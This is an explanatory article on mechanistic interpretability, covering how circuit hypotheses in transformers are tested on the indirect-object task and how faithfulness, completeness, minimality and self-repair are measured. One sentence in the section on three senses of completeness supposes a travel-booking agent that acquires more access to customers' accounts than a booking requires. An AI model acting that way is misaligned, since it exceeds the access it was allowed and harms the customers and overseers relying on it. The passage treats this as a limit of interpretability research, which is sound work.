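# Measuring how completely an interpretability hypothesis accounts for model behavior

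## What an interpretability hypothesis claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. Engineers choose how a network learns, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. Nobody specifies the resulting computations in advance, so researchers who want to know how a network arrives at an answer have to form hypotheses and test them. A hypothesis claims that certain parts of the network matter for a particular behavior and describes what those parts compute.

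An interpretability hypothesis can be correct and still leave most of the behavior unexplained. An analysis may find one real causal pathway without finding the others that contribute to the same output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's main limitations in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore need a measure of how much of the behavior a hypothesis explains.

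### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current chat assistants. A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. The intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations, and they depend on the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

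*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of what happens between input and output. Each token in the text has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token and its position. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. The final stream is therefore the sum of the starting code and everything the layers added. The last step of the network converts that sum into logits.

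Two kinds of layer add to these streams. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. For instance, a head might copy a name from near the beginning of a sentence into the stream of the last word. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each token separately, using many simple units called neurons to transform what is already in that token's stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Interpretability researchers have studied it more than almost any other model.

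Each part of the network adds its output to a shared sum, so it can affect any later part. Researchers draw this as a graph whose nodes are components (parts an experimenter can intervene on) and whose connections show where one component's output can influence another's input. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to a hypothesis, carries out a behavior. Everything outside the circuit is its complement.

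Researchers choose how finely to divide a network, and that choice greatly changes the number of components they have to consider. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components if each attention head and each whole MLP layer counts as one. Counting individual MLP neurons instead gives between 229,376 and 350,208.

### One task and one number

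The field's standard example is a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The task is still in use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included 40,000 IOI prompts in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and ran them on newer models as well as on GPT-2 small.

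The task is appealing partly because it can be solved by a short procedure that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one left over. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using different groups of attention heads (26 heads in all) for the different steps.

To test such a claim, they used the logit difference to measure how well the network does the task. This is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In an invented example, the network gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" a logit of 11.5, so the logit difference is 3.5. The ratio of two probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits, so "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John". If a component adds 2 to both logits, the difference is still 3.5, so the measure doesn't reflect the work of components that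 only detect that a name should come next.

Researchers average the logit difference over many prompts because a single prompt is weak evidence. If three prompts give 3.5, 4.5 and −0.5, the mean is 2.5, even though the network ranked the wrong name higher on the third. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

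The most obvious alternative measure is the probability of the right answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, recommends the logit difference because components contribute to it by addition, as they do to the residual stream. Probability distorts those contributions because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that damages the network can look like an improvement.

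### Ablation and patching

Watching which components are active during a task shows only correlation. To find out whether a component affects the output, researchers change it and see what happens.

The simplest test is ablation. The experimenter runs the network on a prompt, replaces one component's activation with a value that carries no information about that prompt, and runs the rest of the network as usual. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 1.0, the component mattered. The replacement value could be zero, an average or something else, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues took averages over a second set of prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar as the IOI prompts but no single right answer, so averaging over them keeps the sentence structure but removes the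 information about which name is repeated.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a particular other prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same network. On the IOI task they go like this:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save its activations. Say the logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.5.
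2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary does the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the same quantity comes out at, say, −3.4.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one attention head's activation with the value saved in step 1. If the result climbs to 0.8, that head carries much of the information that separates the two prompts.

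Repeating the third step for every head shows only where the difference between the prompts has an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that deal with the language. The method misses any component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the network depends on it.

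The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behavior needs the originals. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that these tests can identify different components. If either of two heads can supply the right name alone, corrupting them one at a time changes nothing, and an experimenter will wrongly conclude that neither matters. If a later component needs the output of both heads, restoring them one at a time does not bring back the behavior, so the restoration test misses both. A successful restoration can also mislead, because a head near the end of the network may hold an answer that earlier heads computed. Restoring that head brings back the behavior without revealing the earlier heads' role.

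### Two experiments on a whole circuit

Once researchers have identified a circuit, they intervene on many components together, removing either the circuit or everything outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies both interventions to every circuit it evaluates, and most measures in use are variations on one of the two.

In another example with invented numbers, a network has an average logit difference of 3.5 on IOI prompts. Ablating the proposed circuit lowers the average to 0.2, and ablating the complement lowers it only to 3.1. This supports the hypothesis because the behavior nearly vanishes without the circuit and nearly survives on the circuit alone. If ablating the circuit had left the average at 2.8, something outside the circuit would have to be able to do the task. If ablating the complement had left it at only 1.0, the circuit would be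 missing parts that the network relies on. In Barez and colleagues' terms, ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient.

The necessity test is the easier one to pass for a bad reason, because removing a large part of any network tends to hurt its performance, whatever the task. Li and Subramani compared ablating each circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same number and type, and for most of their six tasks, ablating the proposed circuit did more damage. They then made a harder comparison by ablating the other tasks' circuits. When circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, a task lost almost as much accuracy when they removed another task's circuit as when they removed its own. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Those circuits were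 necessary for the task, but largely because they contained MLP layers that nearly every task depends on. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

Both experiments are also limited in what they can establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ablation supports a claim about how that particular edit affects a chosen measure on the prompts tested. It does not show that the circuit is *the* mechanism, because a different circuit might also have passed the test.

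Both experiments test a hypothesis's claim about which parts of the model matter, but testing its claim about what those parts compute requires finer interventions. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* offers one way to do this, which is to treat the hypothesis as a claim about which activations can be swapped for activations from other inputs without changing the behavior. The experimenter then makes those swaps and checks whether the behavior changes.

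### A behavior is an average over inputs

In practice, "the network's IOI behavior" is the mean of a quantity *m(x)*, such as the logit difference, over a set of prompts *D*. Changing either the quantity or the prompts changes the behavior under study, so a statement that a circuit "explains 90%" has no definite meaning until someone specifies both. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior, but they don't say which behaviors or prompts, so the figure gives only a rough sense of scale.

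Small changes to the prompts can greatly affect a model's performance. Wang and colleagues mentioned the indirect object a second time by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked the wrong name first 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the average logit difference was 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop.

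The corrupted prompts used for patching also help define the task being studied. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the network chooses the indirect object over a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object.

An average can also combine inputs that the network handles differently. In IOI prompts, the first clause mentions the indirect object either first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"). *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), like much other work, uses an equal mix of the two orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt and finds that the circuits fall cleanly into two clusters, one for each order. A single circuit for "the IOI task" therefore combines two somewhat different mechanisms.

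### Three senses of a complete account

People who ask whether an explanation is complete may have any of three things in mind.

One kind of completeness is completeness of mechanism, which means the hypothesis includes every part of the network that contributes to a stated behavior on stated inputs, even backup parts that take over only when others fail.

A hypothesis can also be complete over inputs, which means it holds on every input where the behavior could occur, including rare and awkward ones, rather than only on average over some templates.

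The last sense is completeness over objectives, which applies to agents, systems that take a series of actions in an environment. An objective is an outcome that an agent's behavior is organized to bring about. A complete account would identify all of the agent's objectives and explain all of its goal-directed behavior.

A hypothesis can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A circuit might contain everything GPT-2 small uses on the standard IOI prompts and still describe the model poorly on other prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the IOI circuit on two altered versions of the prompts that it should have been unable to solve if it followed the three-step procedure. The circuit's logit differences stayed high while the full model's performance dropped, so the circuit no longer described what the model does on those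 prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared circuit and model on a million pairs of inputs and found that, even within the ordinary templates, the size of the worst mismatches varied considerably with the object and place named in the sentence. Conversely, a circuit could match the model's output on every possible input and still omit a backup head, because the backup has no effect until somebody disables the head it stands in for.

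Even a complete explanation of one behavior may not reveal a model's objectives. Suppose researchers have fully explained how a travel-booking agent picks the cheapest flight, including every backup component and every request a customer could make. Their analysis would not show whether the agent also acts to acquire more access to customers' accounts than a booking requires, because that is a different behavior. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain how a network produces one particular token, and behavior that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. An agent pursues an objective over hundreds or thousands of tokens. A full and correct list of objectives would not explain the mechanism either, since two networks can pursue the same goals through quite different computations.

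## The share of performance recovered

In the earlier example of a whole-circuit test, ablating the complement lowered the average logit difference from 3.5 to 3.1. Researchers need a third number to turn that result into a percentage: the floor, or the score that counts as 0% explained. Changing the floor can move the percentage as much as changing the circuit.

When the behavior is a model's loss, the percentage is called loss recovered. Loss is the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. If the model gave that token a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0 nats.

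loss recovered = (floor loss − hypothesis loss) / (floor loss − intact loss)

The hypothesis loss is the network's loss after the experimenter ablates or swaps everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The share of performance recovered is the floor loss minus the hypothesis loss, divided by the floor loss minus the intact network's loss.

Normalized faithfulness does the same for any behavior *m*:

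*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *N* is the full network and *C* is the circuit, so *m*(*C*) is the behavior with everything outside the circuit ablated. The empty circuit, ∅, is the network with every component ablated. A circuit has the same average score as the empty circuit when *f* = 0 and the same average score as the full network when *f* = 1.

### How the floor sets the score

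If a network has an intact loss of 3.0 nats and a hypothesis leaves the loss at 3.5, the damage is 0.5 nats. The share recovered also depends on the floor. The same hypothesis recovers 4.5 of 5.0 nats (90%) with a floor of 8.0, but 0.5 of 1.0 (50%) with a floor of 4.0.

Redwood Research uses a high floor in its causal scrubbing work. It pairs the model's outputs with labels from randomly chosen other inputs and measures the loss. The team uses this floor because it wants to explain why the model makes its guesses. A researcher with no idea how the model works could propose that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, and that hypothesis predicts exactly the loss on these shuffled pairs.

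Shuffling the labels produces a much higher loss than guessing, because a confident model has a high loss whenever its prediction is paired with the wrong label. For example, a network that always gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 98% has a loss of 0.02 nats. If half the answers are "yes", shuffling the labels raises the loss to 1.97, while answering 50% every time gives a loss of only 0.69. A hypothesis that leaves the loss at 0.80 therefore recovers 60% of the loss when measured from the shuffled loss, but −16% when measured from the guessing loss. Redwood Research warns that the percentage means little as a fraction and mainly helps in comparing one loss with another.

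The formula for *f* uses the fully ablated network's score as its floor, and that score depends on the replacement values. If they all come from a corrupted prompt, ablating everything reproduces the corrupted run. In the earlier IOI example, that run had a logit difference of −3.4, so a circuit that keeps 3.1 of the original 3.5 has an *f* of 94%. If the replacement values leave the network with no preference between the two names, the floor is zero and the same logit difference of 3.1 gives an *f* of 89%.

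The floor should also ablate only the components being tested. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of MLP neurons against a floor with every attention head and MLP neuron ablated, but the circuit run keeps all the attention heads and all the neurons before layer 16. The score therefore includes whatever those parts contribute, and could be above zero even if the circuit contained no later neurons.

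The third option is to use an uninformed guess as the floor, so that a negative score means "worse than guessing". For the IOI logit difference, this floor is zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the original IOI measure as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, which is equivalent to setting the floor at zero. For ordinary text, it is less clear what information the guess should use. Spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and guessing by how common each token is gives a considerably lower loss.

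### Above 100%, below zero, and errors that cancel

A circuit scores above 100% when it does the task better than the full network, which can happen because networks contain components that make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and a circuit that omits them can give the right name a larger logit advantage than the model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that readers tend to misparse at first, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.20 for another. The first circuit's logit difference is about three and a half times the model's, so it has left out something important and is no closer to a full explanation than a circuit at 100% would be.

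A negative score usually means the circuit did worse than the floor. But some extreme scores, positive or negative, come from dividing by a very small gap between the model and the floor. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.05, the floor is zero and the circuit's logit difference is 1.05, the score is 2,100% even though the circuit and the model differ by only 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) checked the unnormalized gaps behind its most extreme single-prompt scores and found that the circuits' logits did not differ wildly from the model's.

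A perfect score can mislead too. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, so *f* = 1, although the circuit is off by 3 on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit likewise matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts.

Measuring the mismatch on each prompt before averaging fixes this. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as an average of per-prompt distances between circuit and model. In the example, the average absolute distance is 3 and the average squared distance is 9, while a perfect match would give 0 for both.

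### Which quantity to recover

The choice of *m* also determines which mismatches the score reflects. Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first, is the least sensitive option. If a circuit's logit difference is 0.1 on every prompt where the model's is 3.5, its accuracy is still 100%.

The logit difference measures how strongly the model favors the right name over a wrong one, but it misses the work of components that only detect that a name should come next. Loss reflects that work because the probability of the right token depends on every competing token. Neither measure shows how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers.

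Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the model's and the circuit's predictions for the next token. Suppose that after an IOI prompt the model gives "Mary" 70%, "John" 10%, "the" 15% and "him" 5%, and the circuit swaps the last two probabilities. Accuracy, loss and logit difference are the same for both, but the KL divergence is 0.11 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so mismatches on different prompts can't cancel out in the average.

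Redwood Research prefers comparing average loss to comparing full output distributions because part of a model's behavior may be noise. Under the stricter standard of matching full distributions, a researcher would have to explain the particular outputs of a randomly initialized network, which does nothing interesting. Whether that is a flaw depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher can ignore the noise when studying how a network manages a task, but may need to account for it when predicting the network's next mistake.

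### Doing the task and matching the model

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want to find the components that help a network do a task, while others want every component with a strong effect on the output, including those that make performance worse. Many studies mix the two, for example by searching for components with any strong effect and then scoring the circuit on how well it performs.

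A circuit can recover most of a model's average performance without reproducing most of its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit picks the same name as GPT-2 small, separating the IOI prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the original 26-head circuit has a normalized faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors, whereas a coin flip between the two names would reproduce half. The circuit gives the right answer on most of the prompts the model gets wrong, but this barely affects the average because errors are rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts).

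A stricter measure did not solve the problem. Three other circuits came from automated methods that use KL divergence to try to match the model's whole output distribution, but with mean ablation they reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of attention head and token position raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Much of the mechanism behind the errors was therefore outside the circuit, where a score based on average performance had given little reason to look.

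The gap does not always appear. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

### Two scores over every circuit size

In their *MIB* benchmark, Mueller and colleagues give each aim its own score. Both scores rate a method of finding circuits rather than a single circuit. The method ranks a network's connections by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from that ranking, keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. If *k* is the share kept and *f*(*Cₖ*) is the faithfulness of that circuit, the scores are:

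- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ *f*(*Cₖ*) d*k*, from *k* = 0 to 1
- integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − *f*(*Cₖ*)| d*k*, over the same range

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve. A higher CPR is better, even above 1, because it rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1. Its best value is 0, and overshooting the model counts against a method as much as falling short.

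A simplified example uses circuits with none, half and all of the model's connections. Method A's circuits have faithfulness 0, 1.4 and 1, and Method B's have 0, 1 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives A a CPR of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.95 and B a CPR of 0.75. For CMD, where lower is better, A's distances from 1 are 1, 0.4 and 0, which give 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, while B scores 0.25. A does better on CPR and worse on CMD because its half-size circuit outperforms the full model instead of matching it.

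In the original *MIB* results, EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, averaging over several steps between the corrupted input and the clean one. Actually patching every connection did not always beat this estimate. On the IOI task, exact patching had a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs for GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85) but a lower one for the newer model Qwen-2.5 (1.21 against 1.63). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the slow exact method on too few examples, and that the effect of ablating one connection imperfectly predicts the effect of ablating many.

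The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a community competition, then invited new entries. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, name an entry by Nikankin and colleagues as especially strong on CMD and Hybrid-Ens, an average of four methods by Mondorf and colleagues, as the strongest on CPR. These are the three settings in which both have scores, with CPR first and CMD second:

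| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

The lead on CMD is only 0.01 on IOI, and on multiple-choice questions with the larger model, Llama-3.1, Nikankin and colleagues' entry did worse than an older baseline (0.45 against 0.09, where lower is better). The baseline scores also match the figures that Mueller and colleagues give for *MIB*'s public test set, while the new entries were tested on a private one, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on which score is used.

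Newer methods have done better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested a gradient method called RelP on five tasks with Llama-3.1 and got the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CPR of 2.13 for its method, GIM, against 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs.

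A method can have a CMD near zero without finding *small* faithful circuits. Both integrals weight all values of *k* equally, so circuits with under 1% of the connections cover only about a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% and everything from 2% upward would have a CMD of about 0.01. There are no measurements between half the connections and all of them, so random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25, which is the area under a straight line from 0 to 1 over that half of the range.

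Edin and colleagues also object to how *MIB* builds circuits for CMD. It ranks connections by the size of their effect, regardless of whether they help or hurt performance. A method that correctly identifies a very harmful component will therefore include it in the smallest circuits, which then perform badly and raise the CMD.

They hold in a toy network where four heads each add 2 to the logit difference and a fifth subtracts 3. The full network scores 5, and the floor is zero. A method that measures all five heads correctly adds the harmful one first, and its circuits score −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. A method that misses the harmful head adds it last, and its circuits score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 5. The accurate method has a CMD of 0.90, and the other has a CMD of 0.42.

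The fault comes from ranking by size of effect, not from trying to match the model. *MIB* also accepts circuits that researchers have chosen directly, so a method can leave out a harmful component until the circuit contains enough helpful ones to offset it. Nikankin and colleagues did something similar in the shared task, reserving a fixed share of each circuit for the most helpful connections and filling the rest by size of effect.

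## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

CPR and CMD both measure how a circuit behaves alone, with the rest of the network ablated. A circuit can score well on them while omitting components the network uses, as long as those components duplicate ones it keeps. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small and responded with three criteria. A circuit should be faithful, meaning it does the task about as well as the whole model; complete, meaning it contains everything the model uses for the task; and minimal, meaning it contains nothing else.

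### The IOI circuit and its backups

The 26 attention heads of their IOI circuit fall into seven groups, which do the following on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", which word came before it |
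| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the result to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names to the output if the name movers stop working |

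Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit *C* is mean-ablated, and *F*(*M*) the average for the intact model *M*. Faithfulness is then the gap

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

and a smaller gap is better. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, against a full logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running throughout. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 87% describes which attention heads matter and not a mechanism that could work without the MLPs.

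Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers to check that they had found them all, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the correct name to the output, and one of the negative name movers now contributed positively to the logit difference. The team added to the circuit the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation, using a cutoff that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four are more mixed.

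### Completeness over every subset

To illustrate the problem, Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical, separate circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and combines their results with an OR, so either circuit is enough. If each can produce a logit difference of 3.5, then *C*₁ alone scores 3.5, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

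The omission shows up when an experimenter damages the circuit and the model in the same way. Completeness requires that for every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

stays small, where *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without *K* and *M* ∖ *K* is the model without *K*. In the example, take *K* to be the whole of *C*₁. Nothing remains of the proposed circuit, so it scores 0, while the model still has *C*₂ and scores 3.5. The incompleteness score is 3.5, the worst possible.

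A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. For *K*, Wang and colleagues used ten random subsets, whole groups such as the name movers, and subsets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole groups all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these subsets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and nobody has a good explanation of why removing this particular combination makes the circuit and the model behave differently.

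For comparison, a smaller "naive" circuit has 13 heads, with no backups and no negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so it is more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads easily shows that it is incomplete, because the model still works without the name movers and the naive circuit doesn't. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits have similarly large incompleteness scores.

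Random choices of *K* are therefore good enough to rank two circuits but not to show that either is complete. Completeness is defined over every subset, so a single bad *K* refutes it, but a random sample of harmless ones can't establish it. Doubling the circuit from 13 heads to 26 fixed the failures that Wang and colleagues knew to look for but improved the worst case only slightly. How much the worst case matters depends on how the circuit will be used. GPT-2 small never ordinarily runs with five of its heads missing, so a high greedy score might be tolerable to someone explaining its ordinary behavior, but not to someone predicting what happens when part of a model is disabled.

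### Minimality

Redundancy also complicates the search for unnecessary parts. In the OR example, a circuit containing both *C*₁ and *C*₂ has nothing superfluous in it, but removing any one component changes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the experimenter to remove something else first. A circuit is minimal if for every component *v* there is some set *K* of other components in the circuit for which

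|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

is large. In the example, removing *C*₂ first makes every component of *C*₁ essential.

Minimality is much easier to satisfy than completeness, because one suitable *K* for each head is enough. All 26 heads pass, but Wang and colleagues set the threshold at only about 1% of the model's logit difference. The scores range from 1.30 for one of the duplicate token heads down to 0.04 for two of the backups. The three name movers, which write the answer, score only 0.20 to 0.36. This is expected, because the sets *K* used for the name movers left in place the eight backups that can substitute for them.

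### A cheaper definition

Many researchers now use "completeness" for something simpler, the earlier necessity test of removing the circuit and measuring what is left. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, adopt it on the grounds that testing too few subsets *K* gives unreliable results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats completeness as another name for necessity and measures the accuracy that remains when only the complement is running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* puts the result on the same scale as normalized faithfulness:

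completeness = (*F*(*M* ∖ *C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

Here *F*(∅) is again the fully ablated network's score. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing of the behavior survives without it.

The removal test is a special case of the original definition. If *K* is the entire circuit, the incompleteness score is |*F*(∅) − *F*(*M* ∖ *C*)|, the numerator of the formula above. If *K* is empty, the score is |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)|, which is faithfulness. Faithfulness and the removal test therefore cover only the two extreme choices of *K*.

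The definitions can disagree even when a circuit passes one of them perfectly. Chen and colleagues analyze circuits as combinations of logic gates. In their toy network, one part works only if heads A1 and A2 are both present (an AND gate), another works if either A3 or A4 is present (an OR gate), and the output adds the two. If each part contributes 1, the full network scores 2. A circuit made of A1, A3 and A4 passes the removal test perfectly, because A2 can do nothing without A1 and the network's score drops to 0. But that circuit scores only 1 on its own because it lacks A2, so the original definition counts it as incomplete, with an incompleteness score of 1 when *K* is empty. Conversely, a circuit made of A1, A2 and A3 scores 2 on its own but fails the removal test, because A4 keeps the network's score at 1.

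Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, while the smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs only one input to each AND gate but every input to each OR gate.

A circuit can pass both the faithfulness and removal tests and still be incomplete. Suppose a network succeeds when head A and at least one of heads B and D are working. The circuit {A, B} succeeds alone, and removing it destroys the behavior because D is useless without A. It passes both tests perfectly but omits D. Only an intermediate choice of *K* reveals the omission. When *K* = {B}, the circuit fails but the full model still succeeds by using D. The naive IOI circuit has roughly this structure, with the heads that detect the repeated name as A, the name movers as B and the backups as D.

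### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it occurs in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied models recalling facts and found that when they knocked out one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the answer. This surprised them because models don't undergo this kind of damage in normal use, so protecting against it seems to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundant components, but they did not test this.

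Because of self-repair, ablating components one at a time underestimates their importance, as in the earlier case of two heads that can each supply the right name. The name movers and the backups compensate for each other in the same way. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this error in GPT-2 small. In their setup, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

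Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models, using text from the whole training distribution instead of a single task. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded what was lost. They identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits, so removing one component changes how much all the others contribute. The other is a sparse set of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

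Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that erasing of this kind is the main explanation and that "backup" is the wrong picture. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the answer. They then turned that signal down gradually instead of deleting it. A spare part that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls past some level. Most of the later components they tested responded in proportion from the start, along a straight line:

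contribution = *own* + *γλ*

Here *λ* is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and *γ* and *own* are constants. If *own* is 0.5 and *γ* is −1, the component subtracts 0.5 from the right answer in the normal model and adds 0.5 when the signal is removed. An experimenter who only removes the signal therefore sees the component start to favor the right answer, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights.

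Of the 81 components tested in the four models, 68 had reliable slopes, and 52 of those were counterweights. The IOI results are similar but less clear. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested fit the line, and all seven were counterweights. Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer.

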